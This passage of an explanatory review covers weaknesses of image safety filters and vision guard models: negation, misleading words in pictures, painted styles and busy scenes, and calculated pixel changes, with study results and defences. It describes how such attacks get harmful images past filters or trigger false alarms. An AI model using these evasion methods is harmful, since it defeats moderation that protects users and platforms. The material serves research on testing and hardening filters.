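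Detailed rules also helped in advertising. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, tested a model on advertisements with text and a picture, changing one section of the policy at a time. For financial claims, F1 was 50% without the relevant section, 55% with a one-sentence version and 83% with the section experts wrote. The expert section made little difference for misleading advertisements, where the three scores were 71%, 70% and 74%. Shortening policy sections that an AI system had drafted lowered the scores in three of four categories, perhaps because it removed qualifications that matter in borderline cases.

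In these results, extra detail often improves verdicts, which partly answers the objection about length. But both studies varied the amount of policy text while keeping the correct labels the same, so neither tested whether a model reverses its verdict when one exception deep in a long policy changes. Turk (2026) argues in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written prompt can't fully control a model's behaviour, and the low PSS scores support this even for short policies.

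### Exceptions and negation in embedding filters

An embedding filter follows some policy changes more reliably than a guard model. If the operator deletes the description "a gun", the filter stops comparing pictures with it, whereas a guard model may continue to block guns after the policy permits them. Adding a description is just as simple, but descriptions that contain words like "no" or "except" cause difficulty.

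Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested whether CLIP could choose the correct description of a picture from four. On one set of photographs, it was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated that something was present, but only 3% when it stated that something was absent, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP often chose a sentence such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog, because the word "dog" matched the picture and "not" had little effect. Larger versions of CLIP did no better.

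A filter for the school website might compare each picture with "an advertisement showing a gun" and "an advertisement with no gun". The second description is meant for safe pictures but also matches pictures of guns. The rifle advertisement could have a similarity of 0.26 to both descriptions, which gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.5 under the softmax rule.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) sets out the conditions a shared embedding must meet to represent negation properly. For example, a picture of a gun would have to be less similar to "no gun" than to any other text, even a description of a bowl of soup. CLIP's training does little to produce this arrangement, because captions rarely mention what a picture doesn't show.

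Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found that CLIP does represent negation internally. A simple classifier could tell ordinary captions from negated ones with at least 99% accuracy, using the vectors in a middle layer of the text encoder. Shifting the vectors in the direction that separates the two groups raised the share of simple negated queries with a correct top result from 45% to 54%, so a filter that relied on this method would still make many mistakes. Most versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle negation were only slightly better than the original on a harder test.

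A builder can keep the negation out of the description. For the identity service, the filter can compare each picture with "an identity document" and block those that are not similar enough. An exception for museums needs two comparisons. The filter blocks a picture if it is close to "a gun" but not to "a museum exhibit". Google's out-of-scope descriptions for advertisements work similarly.

An exception is harder to apply when it depends on how the parts of a picture relate to each other. An advertisement for a modern pistol, photographed in front of a museum cabinet, may be close to both descriptions, and the filter would let it through. The exception is meant for guns that are exhibits, but the two similarity scores don't show whether the gun is in the cabinet or for sale in front of it.

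## Written words inside images

A filter with the right descriptions and a clear policy can still misjudge a picture because of words written in it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) first described this typographic effect. In one example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod.

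OpenAI's summary of the research describes units inside CLIP that each respond to one idea in several forms. One unit responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Someone can mislead the model this way using only pen and paper.

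It can also happen by accident. Advertisements, memes and screenshots are full of words, many of which don't describe what the picture shows.

### Why captions teach a model to read

During training, CLIP has to match each picture in a batch with its caption. Suppose one picture is a poster for a summer jazz festival, and its caption repeats the words on the poster. Recognising a saxophone on the poster would rule out some of the other captions, but reading the words makes the right one easy to identify. Because training reduces matching errors, the image encoder learns to read if enough captions repeat the words in their pictures.

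Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions repeat words that appear in the picture. They studied LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the internet used to train open versions of CLIP. Their software detected writing in 54.6% of the pictures. In 61% of those, or about a third of the whole collection, the caption repeats at least one of the words.

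The researchers then painted over the repeated words and used OpenAI's CLIP to measure the similarity between each picture and its caption again. The average was 0.299, compared with 0.334 when they painted over randomly placed areas instead. The words therefore raised the average similarity by about 0.035, which is a lot for an embedding filter because a description with a lead of 0.035 gets a probability of 97% under the softmax rule. Some pictures, however, matched their captions better without the words.

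To test whether the captions cause the effect, Lin and colleagues trained new models on selected parts of LAION-2B. Models trained on captions that repeat much of the writing in their images became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to classify pictures by description.

The way people select training data probably makes this worse. LAION-2B includes only image-caption pairs with a similarity of at least 0.28, as measured by OpenAI's CLIP. Because CLIP gives higher scores to pictures that contain words from their captions, this filter favours such pictures, and models trained on them also learn to rely on text.

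### Photographs with misleading notes

The largest test on real photographs is Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues' *SCAM* (2025). Nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, which gave 1,162 pictures of 660 kinds of object. The researchers made a second version of each picture by covering the word with the colour of the note, and a third by putting the word back digitally. Each model had to choose between two labels, the name of the object and the word on the note.

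Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and the digital word by 36. The table shows some of these models, followed by vision-language models that answered the same question in words.

| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336, trained by OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
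| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's encoder chose the word on the note for two thirds of the photographs, which is much worse than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

Models with the same architecture scored between 68% and 92% depending on their training data. One collection gave 88.7% before its builders used CLIP scores to select from it and 71.2% afterward, which supports the idea that this kind of selection passes the problem on. Model size had no clear effect among the 99 models, but larger notes misled them more.

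The LLaVA models all use the encoder in the first row of the table. LLaVA-1.6 34B still reached 84.9%, so a strong language model can apparently correct many of the encoder's mistakes. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B did worse than the much smaller LLaVA-1.6 34B, so size alone isn't enough. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, and current ones may well do better than GPT-4o.

It is less clear what the models respond to. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) altered misleading text in 600 test cases in two ways. Two vision-language models answered 57.1% of the questions correctly with the unaltered text and 88.9% without it. Changing how the text looked, for example by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its content raised it to 86.6%.

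Lu and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the words drives the effect. However, the second group of changes included deleting the text and covering it with a blank patch, which remove its appearance as well as its meaning. To better separate the two, Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, built pairs of words that mean the same but look different and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning.

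Lu and colleagues also found that words in an image affect the answer much more when they are relevant to the question. A written colour can change the answer to a question about the colour of a cloth, but an unrelated word has little effect. Shop names and watermarks in ordinary uploads therefore probably affect a guard model less than the words in these tests, which the researchers chose to compete with the right answer.

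### How the words reach the image vector

The image encoder in most versions of CLIP is a vision transformer. It cuts a picture into small square patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. An extra summary token starts without any content from the picture and collects information from the patches layer by layer. After the last layer, the model turns the summary token into the image's vector in the shared embedding.

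Attention heads move information between tokens. To update the summary token, a head gives every token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds the weighted average of the tokens' content to the summary token. Each layer has several heads, which can specialise.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about written words. They first trained simple classifiers on the summary token at each layer to predict the object in the picture and a misleading word printed over it. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word with more than 99% accuracy.

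The researchers then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by how much of its attention went there. For one picture, the score is

attention on patches with text / attention on all patches

If a head gives a weight of 0.5 to the summary token, 0.4 to patches with text and 0.1 to the other patches, its score is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. If the text covers a seventh of the picture, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the patches would score only 0.14. A few heads in the later layers scored far above the rest.

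A high score doesn't prove that a head matters, so the method tests the heads one by one, starting with the highest score. It switches each head off by setting its contribution to the summary token to zero, and keeps it off only if accuracy improves on pictures with misleading words. The search stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have failed to help. This switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest encoder, and at most 10.1% of the heads in any encoder.

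The table gives results on ImageNet-100, a set of pictures in a hundred classes. For comparison, Hufe and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, shown in the last column, which uses a text detector to find the writing and blurs it before the picture reaches the encoder.

| Encoder | No added word | Added word | Added word, heads off | Added word, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
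| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

The largest gain from switching off heads was 22.06 percentage points, for ViT-G. This recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to the added word. On ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures, no encoder lost more than 0.7 points, although ViT-L lost 1.7 points on a test with aircraft. The method also helped a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one test set, misleading labels lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads raised it back to 81.4%.

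Two findings support the claim that these heads carry the words. Switching them off barely affects how the model handles ordinary pictures. The misleading word also became more effective when the researchers directed more of the heads' attention to the patches, and less effective when they directed less.

Blurring, though, was the better defence on all five encoders, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and it changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring requires text detection for every image, while switching off heads is a one-time change that adds no computation per image. The words in this test were also in standard printed fonts, which a detector can find easily, so blurring would probably do worse on handwriting or decorative lettering.

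Dyslexify protects only the summary token, which is a more serious limit for guard models. Models such as LLaVA pass the patch tokens to the language model, and these tokens still contain the words.

### Two later methods on the same tests

An attention head may attend to text without passing on the text's content. Two 2026 methods from the same University of Virginia team therefore also examine what each head passes on.

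The July method, from Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, picks many random directions in the space of a head's outputs. For each direction, it calculates how much patch j contributes:

contribution of patch j = Aⱼ × (Vⱼ − F)

Aⱼ is the head's attention to the patch, Vⱼ measures how far the patch's content points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of the Vⱼ values. A positive result means that more attention to the patch would strengthen the head's output in that direction. The method averages the positive results separately for patches with and without text, then divides the text average by the sum of the two averages to get the head's score. A head whose score is well above the average for its layer counts as a text head. The search uses 1,280 pictures and takes less than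 a minute.

The November method, from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), first trains a separate model to break each head's output into simpler features. Pictures that activate a visual feature, such as one for Siamese cats, usually look alike, while pictures that activate a text feature may share only similar words. The method can therefore find likely text heads without labels, by looking for heads whose features respond to very dissimilar pictures.

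The November paper also adds a gate that switches off a text head only if the head's output for the current picture is much larger than its usual output for pictures without text. On the largest encoder, scores on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 points when the heads were switched off for every picture, but by only 0.4 points with the gate.

The table compares average accuracy over the same five encoders. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that learns an extra token to place before each class name. The last three columns show accuracy on sets of photographs with misleading handwritten notes.

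| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| July method | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| November, text contribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| November, picture similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
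| November, picture similarity with gate | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The November paper reports a gain of up to 46.9 points, but that is for one encoder on one test, and its averages are not clearly better than the July paper's. The July method does better on two of the three sets of photographs. The November method's main advantage is its gate, which almost eliminates the drop in performance on ordinary pictures but reduces protection by a few points.

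Small differences in the table mean little. Disentangling has only 180 photographs and PAINT only 110, and repeating the July method with different random directions changed some PAINT results by several points. The unprotected encoders also averaged 51.3% on Disentangling in the July paper but 45.6% in the November paper, so the team must have used different set-ups.

The benefit nearly disappears for vision-language models. Liu and colleagues applied the July method to the image encoders of seven such models and asked the models questions about pictures with misleading text. Average gains ranged from 0.01 to 1.73 points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 70.1% to 71.7%. These methods are therefore much more useful for embedding filters than for guard models.

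### Two opposite failures in a safety filter

Writing in a picture can make a safety filter fail in two ways that call for opposite remedies. Harmless words can keep the filter from detecting a harmful picture, or the filter may not read words that are themselves harmful.

Suppose a shop photographs a pistol under its sign, which advertises camping equipment. In this invented example, the picture without the sign has a similarity of 0.26 to "a gun" and 0.23 to "camping equipment", which the filter's builder has listed as a safe description. The softmax rule then gives "a gun" a probability of 95%. If the sign lowers the first similarity to 0.24 and raises the second to 0.27, the probability falls to 5%. A filter with a fixed threshold of 0.22 for "a gun" would flag the picture with or without the sign. Safe descriptions help a filter in other ways, but misleading words in a picture can match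 them and so lower the probability of the unsafe description.

Words in an image can also cause false alarms. A filter for tobacco advertising might flag a "no smoking" sign, because the sign contains the word "smoking" and CLIP largely ignores negation.

A filter can also miss an image whose only harmful content is its text. A list of descriptions such as "a gun" or "a knife attack" doesn't cover a threat written in black letters on a white background, and an embedding filter can't rely on CLIP to read the threat. Hufe and colleagues tested whether their five encoders could pick the word in a picture from a short list, and the encoders were right for only 56% to 75% of the pictures. With a longer list, none exceeded about 45%. CLIP therefore reads too poorly to moderate the words in a picture, even though those words can distort how it classifies the picture.

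Most defences against the first failure make the second one worse. After Dyslexify switched off the text heads, the encoders' accuracy at picking the right word fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. The smallest encoder fell from 56% to 25% on the short list. Hufe and colleagues therefore advise against using these encoders where reading matters, which includes any filter that has to catch slurs or threats in images.

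The defence in *QuISE* shows how this can happen even with a safeguard for useful text. It finds the words that could affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing those words with different irrelevant ones in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, that answer replaces the original one; otherwise, the original stands. Across four models, the defence corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the mistakes caused by misleading text and made about 1% of the correct answers wrong.

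The safeguard works for a question such as "What does the sign say?" because the two copies lead to different answers. But a safety filter asks a yes-or-no question. If the original picture contains a slur, the model would answer "safe" for both copies, which are harmless, and the safeguard would discard the correct verdict of "unsafe" for the original.

A model that could tell when to read text and when to ignore it would avoid the conflict. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) tests this with two versions of the same scene, one in which the model needs the text to answer and one in which the text is a distraction. Recent vision-language models and existing defences didn't do well on both versions. The researchers also trained a model on such pairs and report that it resisted misleading text without losing its ability to use text it needed.

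### How much of this concerns moderation

Very little of the evidence comes from moderation. SCAM and the benchmarks for the 2026 methods test whether a model can name an object next to a misleading word. Westerhoff and colleagues mention content moderation only as one area where someone could exploit the effect.

Studies of other tasks give only indirect evidence about safety filters. In *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026), stickers placed in simulated homes misled a CLIP-based robot in 67.8% of 59 trials, but the robot's task was to find household objects. Deepfake detection is closer to a safety verdict. In a test reported in *Nearly Solved?* (Levy and Liebmann, 2024), added text reversed some of GPT-4o's judgements, and its stated reasons often didn't mention the text.

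The effect very probably carries over to embedding filters, which use the same encoders and compare vectors in the same way, but the average loss of 26 points may not. In SCAM, one of the two possible answers is always the word on the note, which gives that word the best possible chance to mislead. A filter usually has no description that matches the words in a picture, so the effect could be smaller. It could also be larger, because harmful content can be harder to recognise than a clock or a cup, and words may have more influence when the visual evidence is weak. SCAM also contains only English words, whereas a large platform has to moderate many languages.

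Developers can measure how words in an image affect a safety filter by taking images already labeled harmful or harmless, adding words or covering existing ones, and counting how many of the filter's verdicts change.

### Checking the picture and the words separately

A filter needs to ignore an image's words in one check and read them in another, so it can run the two checks separately. A text detector first finds the writing. In one check, the program blurs the writing and an image filter examines what remains. In the other, character recognition turns the writing into plain text and a text filter examines it. The service blocks the image if either check finds a violation.

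This makes blurring more attractive than it was in the comparison with Dyslexify. The main objection to blurring was that it requires running text detection on every image, but a filter that has to catch written threats needs text detection anyway.

The second path can also cover categories that an image service leaves out. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, doesn't check images for hate, but it can check a hateful slogan as text if character recognition extracts the words first.

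One model may be able to handle both paths. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) presents an image encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture. Depending on the instruction, its vector represents either the object or the text in the picture. A filter could run this encoder twice and compare each vector with a different list. The tests again used the names of ImageNet objects, so it is unclear whether this would work for slurs or threats.

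If the detector misses some writing, the text filter never receives it, and the image filter receives a picture that still contains the misleading words. Models can miss text that people read easily. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026), people could read both pieces of text in specially designed images, but most of the six commercial models tested usually read only one.

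Filtering the words and the picture separately also loses some meaning. The typeface may matter as well as the words, for example when a slogan uses one associated with an extremist movement. Character recognition discards the typeface, and blurring hides it from the image filter. A guard model that receives the original picture might also miss it. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, found that 15 vision-language models read text almost perfectly but were poor at recognising font styles. The filters could also miss letters and numbers that serve as hate symbols if the text filter's policy doesn't list them.

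Also checking the unaltered picture would reduce this risk, because the image filter would then receive the symbols and typeface too. The service could block an image if any of the three checks finds a violation, so the check of the blurred copy could still catch harm that misleading words hide from the check of the unaltered picture.

Using more checks causes more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless images and the errors are independent, two checks together flag about 4% and three flag about 6%. The real increase should be smaller, because the checks of the original and the blurred picture will often make the same mistakes.

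The text path can also block images that a policy allows. A news photograph of racist graffiti and a picture posted to insult people may contain the same words, and the text filter receives only the words. To apply an exception for news reporting, a guard model needs both the picture and the recognised text. It also needs both to detect joint harm, where the words and the picture each look harmless alone.

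## Changes of style, setting and pixels that alter the verdict

A filter can also misjudge a picture with no writing in it because of the picture's style, its setting or small changes to its pixels. A filter that blocks a photograph of a stabbing may pass an oil painting of the same scene. It may also miss a nude figure in a crowd, or a harmful photograph with slightly altered pixels. Unusual styles and busy scenes occur in ordinary uploads, but the pixel changes described here are calculated to mislead the filter.

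### Photographs and generated pictures

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench partly to find out whether image classifiers work as well on AI-generated pictures as on real ones. They used 158 unsafe keywords to search two public collections, LAION-5B, which contains images from the web, and Lexica, which contains pictures made with generators such as Stable Diffusion. After removing images they couldn't label, they had 5,060 web images and 5,086 generated ones.

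They tested eight classifiers, each only on the categories it covers. The table gives F1 scores for sexual images, which seven of them cover.

| Classifier | Safety training images | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | None | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| NSFW Detector | Real | 78.3% | 67.8% |
| NudeNet | Real | 65.0% | 59.6% |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 69.2% | 81.5% |
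| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 67.4% | 86.6% |
| InstructBLIP | General-purpose model | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 86.6% | 82.7% |

The classifiers trained on real images did worse on generated ones, and the classifier trained on generated images did better on them. The Stable Diffusion filter also lost more than 10 points. It wasn't trained on labelled safety images, but it relies on CLIP, whose training images came from the web before generated pictures were common there.

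The comparison is not entirely fair, because F1 rises with the share of harmful images, and 44% of the generated images are harmful compared with 36% of the web images. If the sexual images differ in the same way, the higher share of harmful images accounts for part of LLaVA's improvement, and the other classifiers' losses are larger than they look.

GPT-4V's overall score was similar on web images (71.2%) and generated ones (70.7%), but its scores in some categories changed widely. From web to generated images, its F1 fell from 55.6% to 25.4% on hate and from 82.7% to 42.2% on deception, but rose from 60.5% to 90.9% on political images. On hate, false alarms were a bigger problem than misses. Across both sources, GPT-4V flagged 42.5% of the harmless images and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones.

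Qu and colleagues found that the classifiers' errors included many generated pictures in a painted style and many grids of four or nine small pictures. To test whether these features cause errors, they took violent and sexual photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly and made versions with an increasingly strong painted style and versions with increasingly fine grids. They discarded versions in which the content had changed, which left 17 photographs and 153 variations. Q16, NSFW Detector and NudeNet generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger and the grid finer.

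Each variation shows the same content as its original, so this is better evidence about style than the comparison of two collections. But the test used only 17 photographs, and the classifiers had already labelled all of them correctly, so their accuracy could only fall. Whether some of the misses count as misses also depends on the policy. Qu and colleagues count a painted nude as unsafe if a photograph of the same scene would be, but a policy that allows nudity in art would not.

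### Scores of newer models

Newer models' scores on UnsafeBench vary widely. *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 84.2% for GuardReasoner-VL, 77.8% to 80.0% for the three SingGuard models, and 57.8% for LlavaGuard. It also reports 54.3% for GPT-5.1 and 49.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, well below the 70.9% that Qu and colleagues reported for the much older GPT-4V. The two studies probably gave the models different instructions, and GPT-4V's score ranged from 61% to 71% depending on the prompt.

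Xu and colleagues report accuracy instead of F1, with 71.4% for SafeVision, 70.3% for GPT-4o, 61.6% for LlavaGuard and 48.4% for Llama Guard 3. About 60% of the images in UnsafeBench are harmless, so a filter that passed everything would be about 60% accurate.

Neither comparison separates web images from generated ones, so a high score doesn't mean a model handles both equally well. Xu and colleagues also built a test set in which 77% of the images are generated. LlavaGuard's accuracy was 54.5% on that set and 72.7% on their set of web images, while SafeVision scored above 91% on both. But the two sets have different categories, which could explain LlavaGuard's lower score.

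Training on generated images seems to help. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench, and it reached an F1 score of 84.4% on the remaining 20%. On a separate set of 800 generated images, it scored 67.5%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-4V.

### Harmful content in a busy scene

A filter may recognise a nude person in an empty room but miss the same person among people in clothes. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) call such changes to the harmless parts of a picture "context shifts" in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*. They used generative models to produce 36,000 forbidden images with varied surroundings. The classifiers they tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content.

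These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, because the researchers designed the images to expose failures. All the images were also meant to be forbidden, so the set can't reveal false alarms.

Embedding filters are sensitive to such changes partly because the encoder compresses the whole picture into one vector. As a rough model, a picture's similarity to "nude" is the average of its parts' similarities, weighted by area. If a nude figure scores 0.25 and its surroundings score 0.15, a picture in which the figure fills 80% of the area scores 0.23, above the Stable Diffusion filter's threshold of 0.19 for that word. If the figure fills 10%, the picture scores 0.16 and passes. Real encoders don't weight every area equally, so the actual effect is less regular.

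A grid has a similar effect because many versions of CLIP shrink each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves about 75 by 75 pixels for each cell of a three-by-three grid.

The filter could also check sections of the picture separately, so that a small figure fills more of its section. This takes more computation and adds false alarms. Nine independent checks that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless sections would flag about 17% of harmless pictures.

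GPT-4o and Gemini process an image as many tokens, so dilution in a single vector can't fully explain their misses. They may still give too little weight to a small part of a scene, or they may recognise the nudity and judge it acceptable in that setting. The miss rates alone don't show which of these happened.

Xie and colleagues used the failures to train a language model that rewrites prompts to make the resulting pictures harder to detect. This made evasion up to six times as likely, and the weakness also appeared in commercial image and video generators. The chance of getting a forbidden picture from DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image generator, rose from zero to over 50%.

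The experiment measures how far the weakness extends, but doesn't show whether retraining the filters on the missed images would correct it. Retraining might help, since fine-tuning LLaVA on generated images improved its results on generated images from another source. But a filter retrained on images of crowds might still miss nudity in a setting those images didn't include.

### Why tiny pixel changes can have a large effect

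A typed request consists of words from a fixed vocabulary. Replacing a word usually changes the meaning, and people can notice an odd replacement. The numbers that make up a picture can change by very small amounts. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 of these numbers.

For small changes, a picture's similarity to a description changes by approximately

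Δs ≈ w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Here δᵢ is the change in one colour value, and wᵢ measures how strongly the similarity responds to it. The positive and negative terms largely cancel when the changes are random, but they all add up when the changes are chosen to give every term the same sign.

Suppose every w has a size of 0.0001 and every colour value changes by 1% of its range. Random changes would typically shift the similarity by 0.01 × 0.0001 × √150,528, or about 0.0004. Coordinated changes of the same size would shift it by 0.01 × 0.0001 × 150,528, or about 0.15. In the earlier fixed-threshold example, a shift of 0.015 was enough to reverse the verdict. Real encoders are more complex than this formula, but it explains why coordinated changes are so much more effective than random ones.

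In an embedding filter, the vector of a forbidden description is an exact target that stays the same for every picture. Similarity to it varies smoothly with the pixels, so someone who has the encoder can calculate whether a small change moves a picture closer or further away. Hiding the words gives little protection if the vectors are public, as they were for Stable Diffusion's filter. The embedding gap doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation either, because the picture only has to cross the threshold, not reach the vector.

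A guard model doesn't store a vector for each description, but its raw score for "unsafe" also varies smoothly with the pixels. The same reasoning applies to sound, because a digital recording is a long series of numbers too.

### How the classifiers in UnsafeBench responded

Qu and colleagues tested seven of their eight classifiers with one kind of random noise and three kinds of calculated change. No colour value could change by more than 1% of its range. For each classifier, they used only images it had labelled correctly and measured robust accuracy, the share it still labelled correctly after the change. The table gives the results for web images.

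| Classifier | Random noise | Average of all four tests | Worst test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 41.7% | 0.2% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 50.7% | 0.1% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 100% | 41.3% | 0% |
| NSFW Detector | 99.9% | 50.7% | 0.1% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 29.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 72.5% | 45.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 56.3% | 16.3% |

The averages overstate the filters' robustness because they include random noise, which barely affected most classifiers. Someone trying to mislead a filter would choose the most effective change, and at least one kind of change reversed almost every verdict by each of the first five classifiers.

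Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers built on large pretrained models are more robust than NudeNet, which its developers trained from scratch. The averages support this, but in the worst test the CLIP-based classifiers did no better than NudeNet, and only the two vision-language models kept a substantial share of their correct verdicts.

Average robustness was up to 10 percentage points lower on generated images for all the classifiers except InstructBLIP. The conventional classifiers tended to be less confident about these images, which suggests that a smaller change could reverse their verdicts.

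### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Meta ran a similar test on one of its own guard models. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) describe a model that can check either a user's prompt, including an image, or an assistant's written response. They counted how many of 100 harmful conversations with images the model classified as safe. The smaller limit in the table is 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, or about 3% of the range.

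| What the model checks | Unaltered image | Changes of up to 3% | Unlimited changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 21% | 70% | 82% |
| The response | 6% | 22% | 27% |

The small changes reversed at least 49 of the 79 correct verdicts on prompts. With only 100 conversations, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, but the increase is far too large to be due to chance.

Checking the response was much safer than checking the prompt. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the model relying mainly on the response's text rather than the image. They therefore recommend checking both prompts and responses. This doesn't help a service that only screens uploaded pictures, which has no response to check.

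Chi and colleagues also tested the model on 100 harmful conversations without images. Adding a calculated string of text to the prompt raised the share of harmful prompts that passed from 4% to 72%, about as high as with small pixel changes. They report that suitable changes are easier to find for images, and that a slight change in brightness is harder for people to notice than a strange string of text. These are the main advantages of images to an attacker, since the final success rates are similar.

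Models also differ in how much pixel changes affect them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision on questions about altered pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy when the pixels changed. A model's score on ordinary tests is therefore a poor guide to its robustness.

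Pixel changes are mainly a concern for uploads, because users cannot edit the pixels of a generated picture if the service checks it before they receive it. They can still ask for a painted style or a crowded scene, so style and setting matter more for checks on generated output.

### Harmless pictures that trigger the filter

Chi and colleagues considered only harmful content that passes as safe. In a footnote, they suggest that making a filter flag safe conversations would not be a useful goal for an attacker. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. If someone circulates altered photographs of pets or landscapes, people may include them in ordinary requests, which the service then blocks. Frequent false alarms could also lead an operator to switch the filter off.

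Researchers tested four guard models, including Llama Guard 3 Vision and LlavaGuard, on photographs of everyday scenes. The models flagged almost none of the unaltered photographs, partly because the researchers had excluded pictures and requests that already caused false alarms. After pixel changes of up to 6% of the brightness range, the models flagged 76% to 86%, even with user requests that hadn't been used to calculate the changes. With changes of up to 3%, they flagged 70% to 81%.

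The researchers could usually also choose which rule the model flagged the picture for breaking. When they aimed for violent crime, Llama Guard 3 Vision put about 80% of the harmless pictures in that category. A service that suspends accounts for such violations could therefore penalise people for sharing a harmless photograph.

However, a guard model that the researchers had not targeted flagged only 0.7% to 3.7% of the altered pictures. They attribute this to the models' different image encoders. A picture designed to trigger one service's filter would probably pass through most others, so circulating it publicly would do much less damage.

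### What the tests assume about the filter

All the tests that used calculated pixel changes against guard models and classifiers assumed full access to the filter, including its weights. Qu and colleagues left out GPT-4V because its weights are not public. Chi and colleagues also gave the simulated attacker the assistant's response, which a real user might never receive. They regard their results as a reasonable upper limit on the risk in practice.

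An attacker can realistically have full access to the guard model if a service runs a public one unchanged, but this is much less realistic if the model is private. Few attacks carried over between models in Shi and colleagues' test, which suggests that attacking a public model would often be a poor substitute for attacking the private one. But that test measured false alarms, and harmful pictures altered to pass as safe might carry over more easily.

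Changing the setting requires less knowledge of the system than calculating pixel changes. Xie and colleagues found that their rewritten prompts also worked on commercial systems whose weights they didn't have. Busy scenes may therefore be a more practical problem for a service with a private filter, even though pixel tests produce more dramatic figures.

### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is to process each picture before it reaches the filter, which can disrupt an attacker's coordinated changes. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 78.4% of altered harmless pictures. Compressing the pictures first lowered this to 71.2%, blurring them lowered it to 67.0%, and averaging neighbouring pixels lowered it to 61.4%. These reductions are modest, and an attacker who expected the processing could choose changes that survive it.

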